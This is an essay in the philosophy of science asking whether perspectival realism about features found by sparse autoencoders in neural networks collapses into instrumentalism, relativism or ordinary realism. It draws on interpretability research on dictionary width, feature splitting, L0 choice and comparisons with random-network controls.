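# Whether perspectival realism about neural network features collapses into instrumentalism or relativism

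## Sparse dictionaries and the philosophical positions at issue

Perspectival realism is the view that science gives knowledge of a mind-independent world, but always from some perspective, such as that of a particular instrument or family of models. To find out what a neural network has learned, researchers use a tool called a sparse autoencoder to break the network's internal activity into simpler parts, and the parts they get depend on how large they make the autoencoder. A perspectival realist can say that several of these decompositions each give real but partial knowledge of the network. Critics in the philosophy of science have argued that perspectivists end up claiming only that their models are useful, allowing incompatible truths, or repeating what realists have said all along. How far this criticism applies to neural networks depends on how sparse autoencoders work and on what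 each philosophical position commits its holder to.

### Activations and directions

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each layer of the model computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, studies one of the simplest kinds of language model, one with a single layer. The activations it examines each contain 512 numbers, one for each artificial neuron.

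Interpreting the neurons one at a time mostly fails. One neuron in this model responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A hypothesis called superposition would explain such mixtures. It holds that the network represents more properties of its input than it has neurons by giving each property its own combination of neurons. This can work because most properties are absent from most inputs. Few passages are in Korean, and fewer still contain both Korean and a web request, so overlaps between the combinations seldom cause confusion.

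A combination of neurons in fixed proportions is a direction. If one pictures an activation as a point in a space with 512 axes, a direction is an arrow of length one in that space, and a step along the arrow changes many neurons together. No more than 512 arrows can stand at right angles to one another, but far more can come close to it, which is what leaves room for superposition. So Bricken and colleagues looked for a set of directions from which they could rebuild every activation, approximately, by adding up a few at a time:

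$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $x$ is the activation, $b$ is a constant offset, $d_i$ is the $i$-th direction, and $f_i(x)$ is the amount of that direction in the activation.

### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns such a set of directions from examples. Its first half, the encoder, turns an activation into a longer list of numbers, most of them zero:

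$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e (x - b_d) + b_e\big)$$

Its second half, the decoder, turns the longer list back into an approximate activation $\hat{x}$:

$$\hat{x} = W_d\, f(x) + b_d$$

Here $n$ is the number of entries in an activation (512 in the example) and $m$ is the number of entries in the longer list. $W_e$ is a table of weights with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, and its row $i$ sets how strongly each neuron counts towards entry $i$. The $m$ numbers in $b_e$ work as thresholds. The $n$ numbers in $b_d$ are the constant offset, which the encoder subtracts at the start and the decoder adds back at the end. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the others unchanged. $W_d$ is a table with $n$ rows and $m$ columns, and its column $i$ is the direction $d_i$. The columns of $W_d$ make up the dictionary. Each entry of the dictionary is a latent, which has a direction, $d_i$,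 and a rule for becoming active, given by row $i$ of $W_e$ and the matching threshold.

Training adjusts all these numbers so as to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{x \in X} \Big( \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_1 \Big)$$

$X$ is the collection of activations in the training data and $|X|$ is their number. The first term inside the brackets is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the sum of the entries of $f(x)$, multiplied by a constant $\lambda$ that the researcher picks beforehand. A larger $\lambda$ pushes more entries to zero but makes the reconstruction worse. The columns of $W_d$ must have length one, because otherwise training could shrink the penalty without making anything sparser, by halving the entries of $f(x)$ and doubling the columns.

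In a toy case, an activation has two numbers, (3, 4), and the offset is zero. A dictionary with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) rebuilds it exactly, with strengths 3 and 4, and the penalty is 7λ. Adding a third direction, (0.6, 0.8), lets a single latent with strength 5 rebuild the activation exactly, and the penalty falls to 5λ. If the first two directions stood for two properties of the text, the third would stand for their combination. Both decompositions fit the activation perfectly, so only the penalty can make training favor one over the other.

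Later designs change some details but keep the same basic tradeoff between accuracy and sparsity. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) replaces the simple sum in the loss with an unspecified sparsity function and allows an extra term, which some versions need to revive latents that never become active.

A dictionary's width, $m$, is the number of latents it contains. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with widths from 512 to 131,072, using about eight billion activations. L0 is the average number of latents active on an input, where a latent is active if $f_i(x) > 0$. In the toy case, the first decomposition uses two latents and the second uses one. Researchers set the width directly, but with the loss above they control L0 only through λ. They also choose the text that supplies the activations. From here on, "perspective"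 means a dictionary together with the choices that produced it.

Bricken and colleagues looked for a measurement that would identify the best set of choices. They hoped that the best dictionary would be the one that minimised the total information in the autoencoder and the data together, but this quantity did not generally correlate with how interpretable the latents seemed or how sparse they were. They relied instead on several signs: whether the latents made sense to a person who inspected them, how often each became active, how good the reconstruction was, and how the method behaved on artificial problems with known answers.

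The loss does not measure how the network uses its activations, so a dictionary could in principle pick up regularities in the training text that play no part in the network's computation. Researchers test for this by intervening on the activations. One latent in the dictionary with 4,096 entries responds to Arabic script, which makes up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. Bricken and colleagues subtracted this latent's contribution, $f_i(x)$ times $d_i$, from the activations and ran the rest of the network as usual. The network became worse at predicting Arabic text. Because the dictionary was not trained on such effects, this result is some evidence that the latent corresponds to something the network uses.

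The caution in "some evidence that the latent corresponds to something" matters because the literature uses the word "feature" for both the latent and what it corresponds to. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) separates the two with a distinction from the philosophy of mind. The vehicle of a representation is the internal item that carries the information, such as a direction, and the content is the external condition that the item stands for, such as Arabic script. In this report, a feature is a property of the input that the network itself represents or uses, a latent is an element of a trained dictionary, and the dispute is over whether latents capture features.

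### Feature splitting

A problem arises when researchers train a second, wider dictionary on the same activations. Bricken and colleagues, for example, looked at latents for base64. Base64 is a way of writing arbitrary computer data, such as an image attached to an email, as text made of letters, digits and a couple of other signs. In the dictionary with 512 latents, they found one base64 latent, which seemed to be active on every token of a base64 string. They found three in the dictionary with 4,096 latents and many more in the one with 16,384, a pattern they called feature splitting.

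Of the three latents at the middle width, one responds mainly to tokens made of letters and another to digits. These two support almost the same predictions about the next token, except that the digit latent gives far less support to another digit. Bricken and colleagues attribute this to how the model splits text into tokens. Two digits in a row would normally form a single token, so the token after a lone digit is probably something else. The third latent responds to base64 strings that encode ASCII text, meaning ordinary keyboard characters. This pattern was not obvious at first, and the clue was a token that decodes to six spaces. Together, the three latents seem to cover the cases in which the single latent in the narrow dictionary is active.

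Splitting is common. The narrowest dictionary has a latent for the word "the" in mathematical prose, which raises the probability of words such as "denominator" and "theorem". The widest of the three has a more specific latent for "the" in writing about machine learning, which raises the probability of "dataset" and "classifier". The finer distinctions therefore appear in predictions as well as in activations. Latents can also merge between one width and the next, so a specific latent does not always come from a single broader one.

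To explain this, Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an idealised set of features that the method would return if the dictionary could be arbitrarily large, and that a narrower dictionary covers roughly the same territory less specifically. If so, a small dictionary summarises a large one, and getting the number of latents exactly right matters less than it might seem. They also allowed that on some versions of the superposition hypothesis the question of the correct number may not be well posed. They were agnostic about whether networks are composed of features at all or whether features are only a convenient description after the fact, but added that the recurrence of similar latents in separately trained models suggests that features have some existence beyond the individual model.

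Leask and colleagues call the hoped-for set of units canonical, meaning that it is unique, complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (none of its members breaks down into others). From experiments with dictionaries of many sizes, they concluded that wider dictionaries are unlikely to arrive at such a set and that the choice of width is subjective. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that no general theorem shows that the features researchers recover are a model's unique and complete inventory.

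The one-layer model has one base64 feature on a literal reading of the narrow dictionary and three on a literal reading of the wider one. The philosophical positions differ over how to interpret these two counts.

### Ordinary realism, instrumentalism and relativism

Most versions of scientific realism share three commitments, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perspectivism in Science* takes from the philosopher Stathis Psillos. The metaphysical commitment is that a world exists independently of minds and theories. The epistemic commitment is that people can have justified true beliefs about it. The semantic commitment is that scientific terms refer to things in it, so that "electron", for example, names something and is not just a tool for calculation.

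A neural network can belong to a mind-independent world even though people build it, because "mind-independent" means only that the facts do not change with anyone's opinion of them. The load a bridge can carry, for example, does not depend on what its engineer believes. Ordinary realism about networks is the view that there are facts about which properties of its input a network represents or uses, that researchers can come to know some of these facts, and that a term such as "the network's base64 feature" can refer to something the network has. On this view, the facts are non-perspectival, meaning that they hold whichever dictionary one consults and would hold even if nobody had trained one.

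These commitments do not include the belief that exactly one dictionary is correct. Michela Massimi's *Perspectivism* (2017) traces something like that belief to what Hilary Putnam called metaphysical realism, the idea that the world is a fixed totality of objects with a single true and complete description. Williams and colleagues find a similar hope in interpretability research, in talk of "ground truth" features and of carving networks at their joints. But a person can give up on the single complete description and keep all three of Psillos's commitments. Ordinary realists therefore have more options than their opponents sometimes allow, which makes it harder to say how a perspectival realist differs from them.

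Instrumentalists reject the literal reading of theories. The standard example is the reception of Copernicus. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism and Antirealism* recounts that Cardinal Bellarmine was willing to treat the sun-centred system as a useful instrument that fitted the observations, while Galileo maintained that the planets really do go round the sun. *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025) classes as instrumentalist the view that theories are "instruments for the classification, manipulation and prediction of phenomena." Instrumentalists can accept that there is a mind-independent world, but they do not infer a theory's truth from its success, and so they give up the claim that its terms refer. An instrumentalist about dictionaries can use the narrow one for a quick survey of a model and the wider one to track down a peculiar behaviour without having to say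 how many base64 features there are, because on this view neither dictionary is meant to answer that question.

Relativism here is the view that a claim is true only relative to a perspective, so that incompatible claims can each be true. "Latent 45 is active on this token" makes sense only when one specifies the dictionary, but anyone can then run the encoder and check, so accepting such claims does not make one a relativist. For Massimi, a view becomes relativist when it lets different perspectives assign different truth values to the same content. The claim that the network represents letters and digits in base64 differently is about the network and mentions no dictionary. Someone who held that this claim is false relative to the narrow dictionary and true relative to the wide one, and that there is nothing more to ask, would be a relativist about features. A relativist can still speak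 of knowledge and reference, but only from within a perspective, and gives up the non-perspectival facts that ordinary realists have in mind.

### Giere's perspectivism

Ronald Giere, an American philosopher of science, gave perspectivism its contemporary form in *Scientific Perspectivism* (2006), starting from the example of colour vision. The colour a person sees depends on the surface, the light, and the human retina, which responds to only some wavelengths. An animal with a different visual system experiences the same scene differently. Both perceive a real external scene, but their visual systems also shape what they experience.

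Giere then argued that scientific instruments are like eyes in this respect. His example closest to the present case is brain imaging. A CAT scan combines X-ray photographs into an image of the brain's structure, while a PET scan detects gamma rays and produces an image of neural activity, and so of the brain's function. The images differ because the machines respond to different things, and doctors choose between them based on what they want to know. Finally, Giere extended the point from instruments to theories, arguing that models also select some aspects of their target and ignore others. Newton's laws, for example, define a different perspective from Maxwell's.

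Giere held that scientists are entitled to claim at most that, according to a well-confirmed theory or reliable instrument, "the world seems to be roughly such and such", not that the theory gives a complete and literally correct picture of the world. He preferred to describe models as similar to their targets in certain respects and well enough for certain purposes, rather than as true. When he did speak of truth, he said that "truth claims are always relative to a perspective".

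By Psillos's three commitments, Giere's view is an ambiguous kind of realism. It is compatible with a mind-independent world. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that it meets the epistemic commitment, because if truth depends on a scientific practice, it seems to depend on what scientists do and on their purposes. Giere also replaced reference with a looser relation of representation, which may or may not be an adequate substitute.

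Massimi's version is more firmly realist. She holds that the world is independent of perspectives, that scientific language should be read literally, and that truth is correspondence with the facts. Only the conditions of knowing are perspectival. Nobody has a privileged standpoint, and people can establish that a claim is true only by the standards of some scientific tradition. But a perspective does not make its own claims true. Ancient Greek astronomers' claims about crystalline spheres were not true even within the Greek perspective, because no such spheres exist.

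Sparse autoencoders fit Giere's description of an instrument quite well. Their output depends on both the activation and the construction of the device, and each dictionary leaves something out, because none reconstructs its activations perfectly. The comparison with brain scanners is weaker. CAT and PET scans respond to different radiation and show different things, structure in one case and activity in the other, so few people would be troubled that the images differ. But two dictionaries of different widths decompose the same activations, and both appear to list the same kind of item, so the scanners are no precedent for dictionaries that disagree about how many items there are. One instrument at two resolution settings might be a better comparison, but whether width is anything like resolution is an empirical question about dictionaries.

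### Perspectival realism about features

Transferred to networks, and stated with enough precision to argue about, the position consists of four theses.

1. Independence: which features a network has does not depend on which dictionaries anyone trains on it, or on what anyone believes about it.
2. Truth: some of the claims about features that researchers base on dictionaries are true, or approximately true, and researchers can know them to be so.
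3. Plurality: researchers can gain such knowledge from more than one dictionary for the same activations, including dictionaries whose latents do not match one to one.
4. Situatedness: whatever researchers learn about features from dictionaries, they learn from some perspective. No choice of width, L0 and training data yields a complete description that owes nothing to the choice.

Independence and truth make the position realist, and plurality and situatedness make it perspectival. In the base64 case, a perspectival realist might say that the narrow dictionary shows that the network registers base64 text, while the wider one shows that it treats digits, letters and encoded ASCII somewhat differently. On this view, both findings are knowledge about the network, and neither dictionary settles how many base64 features there are.

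The plurality thesis allows for more than one dictionary but not for every dictionary, and it needs that limit. In one histogram, Bricken and colleagues saw a cluster of latents that activate on roughly one token in ten million. Almost none of the latents in such clusters were interpretable, and the researchers concluded that the clusters appear to be an artefact of training the autoencoder rather than a real property of the network. A perspectival realist can agree, but anyone who does accepts that a dictionary can contain items that correspond to nothing in the network, and needs to explain how to tell these from the others.

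The truth thesis is about claims, not latents. A latent is a direction with an activation rule, so it is neither true nor false. A statement based on it can be true, for example that the network uses the difference between digits and letters when it predicts the next token. This statement is much more modest than "the network has exactly three base64 features", and it matters a good deal which kind a perspectival realist wants to count as knowledge.

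No one appears to have published a defence of this combination of theses under the name "perspectival realism about features", although several authors come close to it from different starting points.

Williams and colleagues come nearest to perspectival realism. They challenge what they call the One True Decomposition, and point out that feature splitting looks like a defect only to someone who already believes in a unique correct answer. They draw on the life sciences, where one researcher studies an organ and another the molecules inside its cells, and neither level is uniquely the mechanism. They recommend explanatory pluralism, the view that understanding often requires several models that cut across one another and serve different aims. For networks, the aims might be controlling outputs, understanding how a model generalises, or detecting deception. This is close to the plurality thesis.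 It is less clear that they would accept the independence and truth theses, because they want researchers to judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, not by how well it mirrors a unique real structure.

Sandra Mitchell (2019), in *Instrumental Perspectivism*, connects perspectivism and machine learning differently. She asks whether scientists can treat deep learning as they treat a telescope or a spectrometer, as an instrument that extends human abilities to study the world outside the network. The blogger Sean Goedecke suggests a parallel between the concepts that interpretability researchers find in networks and an older dispute about whether people's beliefs are real. Jerry Fodor thought that beliefs correspond directly to physical items in the brain, while Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett thought that they correspond to no such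 individual items but are useful enough in predicting behaviour to be called real. Goedecke says that one could take either position on the concepts found in networks. Davidson and Dennett's position somewhat resembles perspectival realism, since both try to keep realism while conceding something to its opponents.

Others are clearly realists. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that networks contain implicit explanations which researchers can extract and understand. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes mechanistic realism as the position that a network implements one particular algorithm. The paper does not reject this position, but adds that a realist who wants to recover the true algorithm needs evidence that singles it out. Perspectival realists could be seen as doubting that such evidence will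 be found but wanting to keep the word "knowledge" anyway. Their critics would object to using the word without that evidence.

### Three possible collapses

The objection to perspectival realism about features is that its four theses are inconsistent, and that anyone who tries to hold them all will end up with a more familiar view. Massimi sets out three versions of this objection in the debate about science, and each has a counterpart in the debate about features.

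Perspectival realism might collapse into instrumentalism. Margaret Morrison brought this charge against perspectivism using the example of the atomic nucleus, which physicists describe with many mutually inconsistent models. Applied to dictionaries, the charge would be that if researchers accept several decompositions and choose among them according to the task, they can defend only the claim that each is useful for something, and the truth thesis adds nothing to that claim.

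Perspectival realism might instead collapse into relativism. If a perspectival realist insists that each dictionary gives knowledge, and claims drawn from different dictionaries conflict, then the conflicting claims must all be true, which is possible only if each is true relative to its own dictionary. Giere's remark about truth claims suggests this reading. The realist would then have to give up the independence thesis, because there would no longer be a fact about the network's features apart from the dictionaries.

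The remaining possibility is that perspectival realism collapses into ordinary realism. Anjan Chakravartty has argued that a realist can accept what perspectivists say about instruments and models and restate it in terms of non-perspectival facts. For networks, a realist might say that a dictionary of a given width shows how the activations behave when decomposed at that width, and that this fact holds from every point of view. Independence, truth and even plurality would survive, but situatedness would mean only that no single instrument detects everything, which no realist has denied.

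A defence against one of the three charges can strengthen another. If perspectival realists answer the charge of relativism by insisting that all the dictionaries describe the same set of facts, they move towards ordinary realism. They can keep their distance from ordinary realism by saying that the choice of dictionary depends only on the researcher's purposes, but this moves them towards instrumentalism.

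## Whether every dictionary width is a valid view

The arguments that perspectival realism collapses into instrumentalism or relativism both assume that every dictionary width is a valid view of the network. We cannot rely on either argument until we know what "valid" means.

The claim that every dictionary width is a valid view could mean three things, in increasing order of strength. Non-uniqueness is the claim that no number of latents makes a dictionary the full and final list of the network's features. Parity is the claim that all widths are equally good, and that nothing about the network favours one over another. Permissiveness is the claim that any dictionary is acceptable, whatever its width, L0 and training data. The weaker claims do not imply the stronger ones, though they are easy to confuse. No map of a city is uniquely correct, but a map that leaves out half the streets is worse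 than one that shows them, so non-uniqueness does not imply parity. Parity does not imply permissiveness either, because a dictionary could still go wrong for reasons unrelated to its width.

### Eight dictionaries for one network

The most direct evidence on width comes from Leask and colleagues, who trained eight dictionaries on activations from one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. The narrowest had 768 latents, and the width doubled each time, up to 98,304. L0 stayed between 35 and 44. The mean squared error of the reconstruction fell from 2.72 to 1.14 as width increased.

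That fall has two possible explanations. Wider dictionaries might represent the same things more finely, as in the base64 case, or they might represent things that narrower ones miss altogether. Leask and colleagues invented a procedure called stitching to separate these possibilities. A reconstruction is a sum of contributions from individual latents, so one can add the contribution of a wide dictionary's latent to a narrower dictionary's sum and measure the change in error. If the error falls, the latent supplies information that the narrower dictionary lacked, and they call it a novel latent. If the error rises, the narrower dictionary already covered that information and the sum now counts it twice, and they call the latent a reconstruction latent.

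Testing every combination would take far too long, so they sorted latents by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two directions that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. They counted a latent as novel if its similarity to every latent in the narrower dictionary was below 0.7. This cutoff is a rule of thumb, and they had to lower it to 0.4 for two dictionaries trained on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. The GPT-2 dictionary with 1,536 latents contained 657 with no close match among the 768 latents in the narrower dictionary. Adding those 657 to the narrower dictionary cut its error by almost 10%.

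One of the unmatched latents responds to the phrase "make sure". The most similar latents in the narrower dictionary have a similarity to it of only about 0.3. On inputs where this latent is active, the narrower dictionary's error rises from 2.70 to 3.29, about twice the increase in the wider dictionary. The narrower dictionary does not seem to contain even a vaguer version of "make sure".

Some reconstruction latents resembled one latent in the narrower dictionary, as feature splitting would predict, but others resembled several at once, as if the wider dictionary had fused them. Fusing makes a reconstruction sparser, because one active latent for blue squares can replace a latent for blue and a latent for squares. To look for such compounds, Leask and colleagues trained a meta-dictionary, which is a dictionary trained on the directions of another dictionary instead of on a network's activations.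 They used the directions of the 49,152-latent dictionary and gave the meta-dictionary 2,304 entries, about four of which were active for each direction. The direction of a latent for Albert Einstein decomposed into entries for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words beginning with a capital E.

The meta-dictionary explained 55.47% of the variance in the directions. In another test, a language model read descriptions of the entries a latent had been decomposed into and had to pick that latent's own description out of five. It was right for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. But the four wrong answers described randomly chosen latents, so a rough idea of the topic would often have been enough.

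These results support non-uniqueness. The narrower dictionaries are incomplete and many latents in the wide one are not atomic, so none of the widths looks canonical. The evidence of incompleteness is stronger than the evidence against atomicity, because the meta-dictionary leaves nearly half the variance unexplained. Some of that variance may be what makes the Einstein latent specific to Einstein rather than to any famous German scientist.

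The evidence counts against parity between widths. A dictionary that misses "make sure" is worse, in that respect, than one that includes it. When Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of equal width, 94% of latents had a close match, so chance variation in training does not explain the gap. When they used single latents to predict such things as the language of a text or the sentiment of a review, the effect of width on accuracy varied between datasets. In a test of whether deleting the latents for one concept leaves other concepts intact, wider dictionaries tended to do worse. Some widths are therefore better than others for a given task, but no width is best for every task. Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try several widths, and note that they studied only two language models and no very large dictionaries.

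### Whether an untried width could be the correct one

There are more than eight possible widths, and one of them might be correct. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives the best reason so far to think so. It starts from a precise version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which every activation is exactly the sum of at most $K$ directions from a fixed list of $M$, each multiplied by a non-negative strength. Under this hypothesis, the directions are spread out enough for the activation to determine the strengths. The paper also assumes that the inputs are varied enough to produce every combination of $K$ directions.

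Suppose a rival dictionary also reconstructs every activation exactly. By the paper's first theorem, the rival must activate at least $K$ latents on some input. If it has fewer than $M$ latents in total, it must activate at least $2K$ at once on some input. If it has exactly $M$ latents and never activates more than $K$ at once, it is the original dictionary with its latents in a different order.

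On this theory, $M$ is the correct width, and non-uniqueness is false as a claim about the network. But the theorem assumes the hypothesis, and Peng and colleagues remark that one could take so strong a conclusion as evidence against that hypothesis. Their case for it rests on tests of its predictions, such as their finding that about 70% of the latents in dictionaries of about 4,000 have matches at every larger width they tried. The theory also does not pick out any existing dictionary as the right one, because nobody knows $M$, real dictionaries rebuild activations only approximately, and, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes, researchers choose the width, which is distinct from the unknown number of features.

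We therefore have good reason to think that no dictionary trained so far has a legitimate claim to be the uniquely correct one, but whether such a dictionary could exist is an open question. If a dictionary with $M$ latents would give a complete description that did not depend on anyone's choices, the perspectival realists' situatedness thesis is false.

Another theoretical result gives reason to doubt that simply training wider dictionaries would produce the correct list of features. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that if a dictionary perfectly minimises the standard loss, none of its latents is active only when some other latent is. A latent for base64 and a latent for digits in base64 would break this rule, because the digit latent would be active only when the base64 latent was. Minimising the loss therefore splits the broad latent, even if the network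 has a base64 feature alongside its narrower ones. If the width keeps growing, the splitting continues until every group of activations that point in the same direction has its own latent. Such a dictionary would catalogue the training data and reveal very little about the network.

Dorrell's result applies to a loss that penalises the sum of the latents' strengths. Peng and colleagues instead limit the number of active latents, and under their assumptions a large enough dictionary contains both the broad latent and the specific ones. The behaviour of a very wide dictionary may therefore depend on the autoencoder's design. Either way, the disappearance of a base64 latent is poor evidence that the network has no base64 feature.

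### Dictionaries of random networks

The most damaging conclusion for perspectival realism would be that every dictionary gives knowledge, which nobody wants to say. Rejecting that conclusion requires a test that some dictionaries fail, but the tests in common use rule out few.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained dictionaries on networks with random weights. They used open language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and made several random versions of each. One version replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread as the trained weights. Another did the same but kept the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens when they enter the model. A third was the model before training. As a control, they kept the trained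 model but replaced the embeddings with noise, drawn anew every time a token occurred. Each dictionary was 64 times as wide as the activations, had 32 latents active at a time and was trained on 100 million tokens.

Heap and colleagues then scored 100 latents from each dictionary for interpretability. A language model wrote an explanation of what activated each latent, then used it to judge whether the tokens marked in a passage were ones that activated the latent. If a high score reflected something the network had learned, the trained network should have scored much higher than the random ones. In the largest model the scores overlapped, and only the noise control scored close to chance. The gap was wider in the smallest models, which fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that such scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. In one of the smaller models, Heap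 and colleagues also varied the dictionary width eightfold and found the same pattern.

The likely reason is that a random network still passes on information about which token it received. In the untrained version of the largest model, one latent responded to the word "trainers" and another to "papers", and latents like these are very easy to explain. Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread grew from the early layers to the late ones, while in random models it stayed low. Only the trained models had latents that were both spread over many tokens and easy to explain. The usual score missed this difference. Heap and colleagues say explicitly that their result does not show that dictionaries of trained networks fail to capture anything learned.

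It is true that the "papers" latent's direction goes with the word "papers" in this network's activations. But the latent does not support the claim that the network has learned something about papers or uses it to predict text. The experiment therefore limits what one may infer from a dictionary, since a latent can be interpretable without being a feature that training produced.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, reversed the experiment by keeping the trained network and making part of the dictionary random. In one version the random directions stayed fixed, so training could adjust only the rules for when each latent became active. In a softer version each direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The best of these partly random dictionaries scored almost as well as ordinary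 ones, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability and 0.69 against 0.72 for predicting a concept from a single latent. Another test swapped latent values between, say, "Paris" and "Tokyo" to see whether the model would then place Paris in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French. On this test the best partly random dictionaries scored 0.73 and ordinary ones 0.72.

These comparisons are a little less damning than they look. A direction held to a similarity of 0.8 can still turn by up to 37 degrees, which leaves a lot of room for learning. When the directions were fixed, the score on the swapping test dropped to about 0.6, and the share of variance explained fell from 0.85 to 0.58. Predicting concepts from single latents stayed just as accurate at some settings, probably because among tens of thousands of latents a few will match almost any concept by luck. Korznikov and colleagues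 describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate dictionaries, not as a verdict on dictionaries in general. An intervention like the one on the Arabic latent is still evidence, but it is stronger evidence if the same intervention on a comparable random direction has less effect.

### Dictionaries with the wrong L0

Researchers have usually treated L0 as a matter of preference, with a lower value giving a sparser but less accurate reconstruction. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) showed that some values produce wrong latents. They built artificial activations from known features so that they could check the latents against those features. The simplest case had five features, with two present on average. They started a dictionary at the correct solution, fixed its L0 at 1.8 instead of 2, and continued training. The dictionary moved away from that solution,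 and four of its latents each took on part of the fifth feature, which tended to occur together with theirs.

A smaller example shows why. Suppose that there are two features at right angles, each with strength 1 when present, and a dictionary with two latents of which only one may be active at a time. The second latent points along the second feature. The first latent starts out along the first feature and then tilts towards the second by an angle $\theta$. Let $P_1$ be the probability that the first feature occurs alone and $P_{12}$ the probability that both occur together. The expected squared error is

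$$P_1 \sin^2\theta + P_{12}\,(1 - \sin 2\theta)$$

For a small angle, the error is roughly $P_1\theta^2 + P_{12}(1 - 2\theta)$. Tilting adds error in proportion to the square of the angle and removes error in proportion to the angle, so a small enough tilt always lowers the total if the features ever occur together. With $P_1 = 0.3$ and $P_{12} = 0.1$, the best tilt is about 17 degrees, which cuts the error from 0.10 to 0.07. The latent then represents a mixture of the two features, not either one alone.

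The same thing happened with 50 features, of which 11 were present on average. A dictionary with an L0 of 11 recovered them all. With an L0 of 18 it got some wrong, and with an L0 of 5 every latent was affected. But at an L0 of 5, the wrong dictionary had a lower reconstruction error (2.73) than a dictionary with the correct directions (4.88), so choosing between them by reconstruction error would have meant rejecting the correct one.

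With a real network there is no answer to compare with, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso proposed an indirect sign. Latents that share pieces of the same features should be less close to right angles with one another, and one can measure this by the average similarity over all pairs of latents, ignoring signs:

$$c = \frac{2}{m(m-1)} \sum_{i<j} |d_i \cdot d_j|$$

In the artificial cases, $c$ was lowest at the correct L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then trained dictionaries with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and on Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta. In both, $c$ rose sharply once L0 dropped below about 200, and accuracy on more than 100 prediction tasks peaked at about the same L0. Many published dictionaries have an L0 under 100. The curve for one layer of Gemma was nearly flat over a wide range, and they say the measure is better at ruling out bad L0 values than at finding the best one.

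The right L0 also depends on the width. For a dictionary with only 25 latents, trained on the same 50 features, it was 7.6 rather than 11. Leask and colleagues increased the width of their GPT-2 dictionaries 128-fold while L0 barely changed, so some of the fusing of features into compounds may come from an L0 that was too low for the wider dictionaries rather than from the width itself.

Even at its best L0, the dictionary with 25 latents mixed in pieces of features it had no room for. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found in *Feature Hedging* that this hedging happens when a dictionary has fewer latents than there are features and the features are correlated, and that it gets worse as the dictionary gets narrower. Some of a narrow dictionary's latents are therefore contaminated as well as coarse, and a claim based on a contaminated latent may be partly false. This is a problem for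 perspectival realists, who would probably like to say that a narrow dictionary gives coarse but true information.

A dictionary with the correct width and L0 can still miss most of the features. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial data from 3,200 features and trained dictionaries with 3,200 latents and the correct L0 of 20. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, three of the four dictionary designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the best recovered 43%. All four explained about 71% of the variance. Even a researcher who knew the correct width would need other ways to tell a good dictionary from a bad one.

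### Tests that do not assume a preferred width

For a real network, such tests have to work by comparison, and the comparison can hold the width fixed. *What does the Particle Transformer know about QCD?* (2026), a study of a particle-physics network, compares each dictionary with two controls of the same width. One is trained on activations from an untrained copy of the network, and the other on activations whose 128 numbers are shuffled separately, which preserves the range of each number but destroys their combinations. The usual quality scores did not separate the real network from these controls, so the study tests latents one by one for whether they affect the network's output, match known physical quantities and reappear when training starts from a different random seed. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) also sorts latents by whether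 they reappear across seeds.

Other measures do separate trained networks from random ones. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, use one that requires only the dictionary's directions. For each latent they compute its leverage, $h_i = d_i^\top (W_d W_d^\top)^{-1} d_i$, which is close to 1 if the other directions do little to cover $d_i$ and close to 0 if they cover it well. They combine these values into a ratio:

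$$R = \frac{n}{m(m-n)} \left( \sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{1}{h_i} - m \right)$$

$R$ equals 1 when all latents have the same leverage, and random directions come within 0.0005 of that. In 40 published sets of directions, most of them from sparse autoencoders, $R$ ranged from 1.0055 to 1.2018. Dictionaries trained by the same recipe on a random copy of a network stayed between 1.0038 and 1.0065 in all ten layers that Borobia and colleagues compared. The two ranges overlap slightly, so $R$ is more useful for comparing a dictionary with its own control than as a fixed pass mark. The comparison also rests on only one network and its random copy. But the excess over 1 varied with the depth of the layer and not with the width of the dictionary, as one would want from a width-neutral test. Similarly, in *The Signs Were Always There* (2026), a method that searches for features without a dictionary produced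 no coherent features in 200 attempts on each of three untrained language models.

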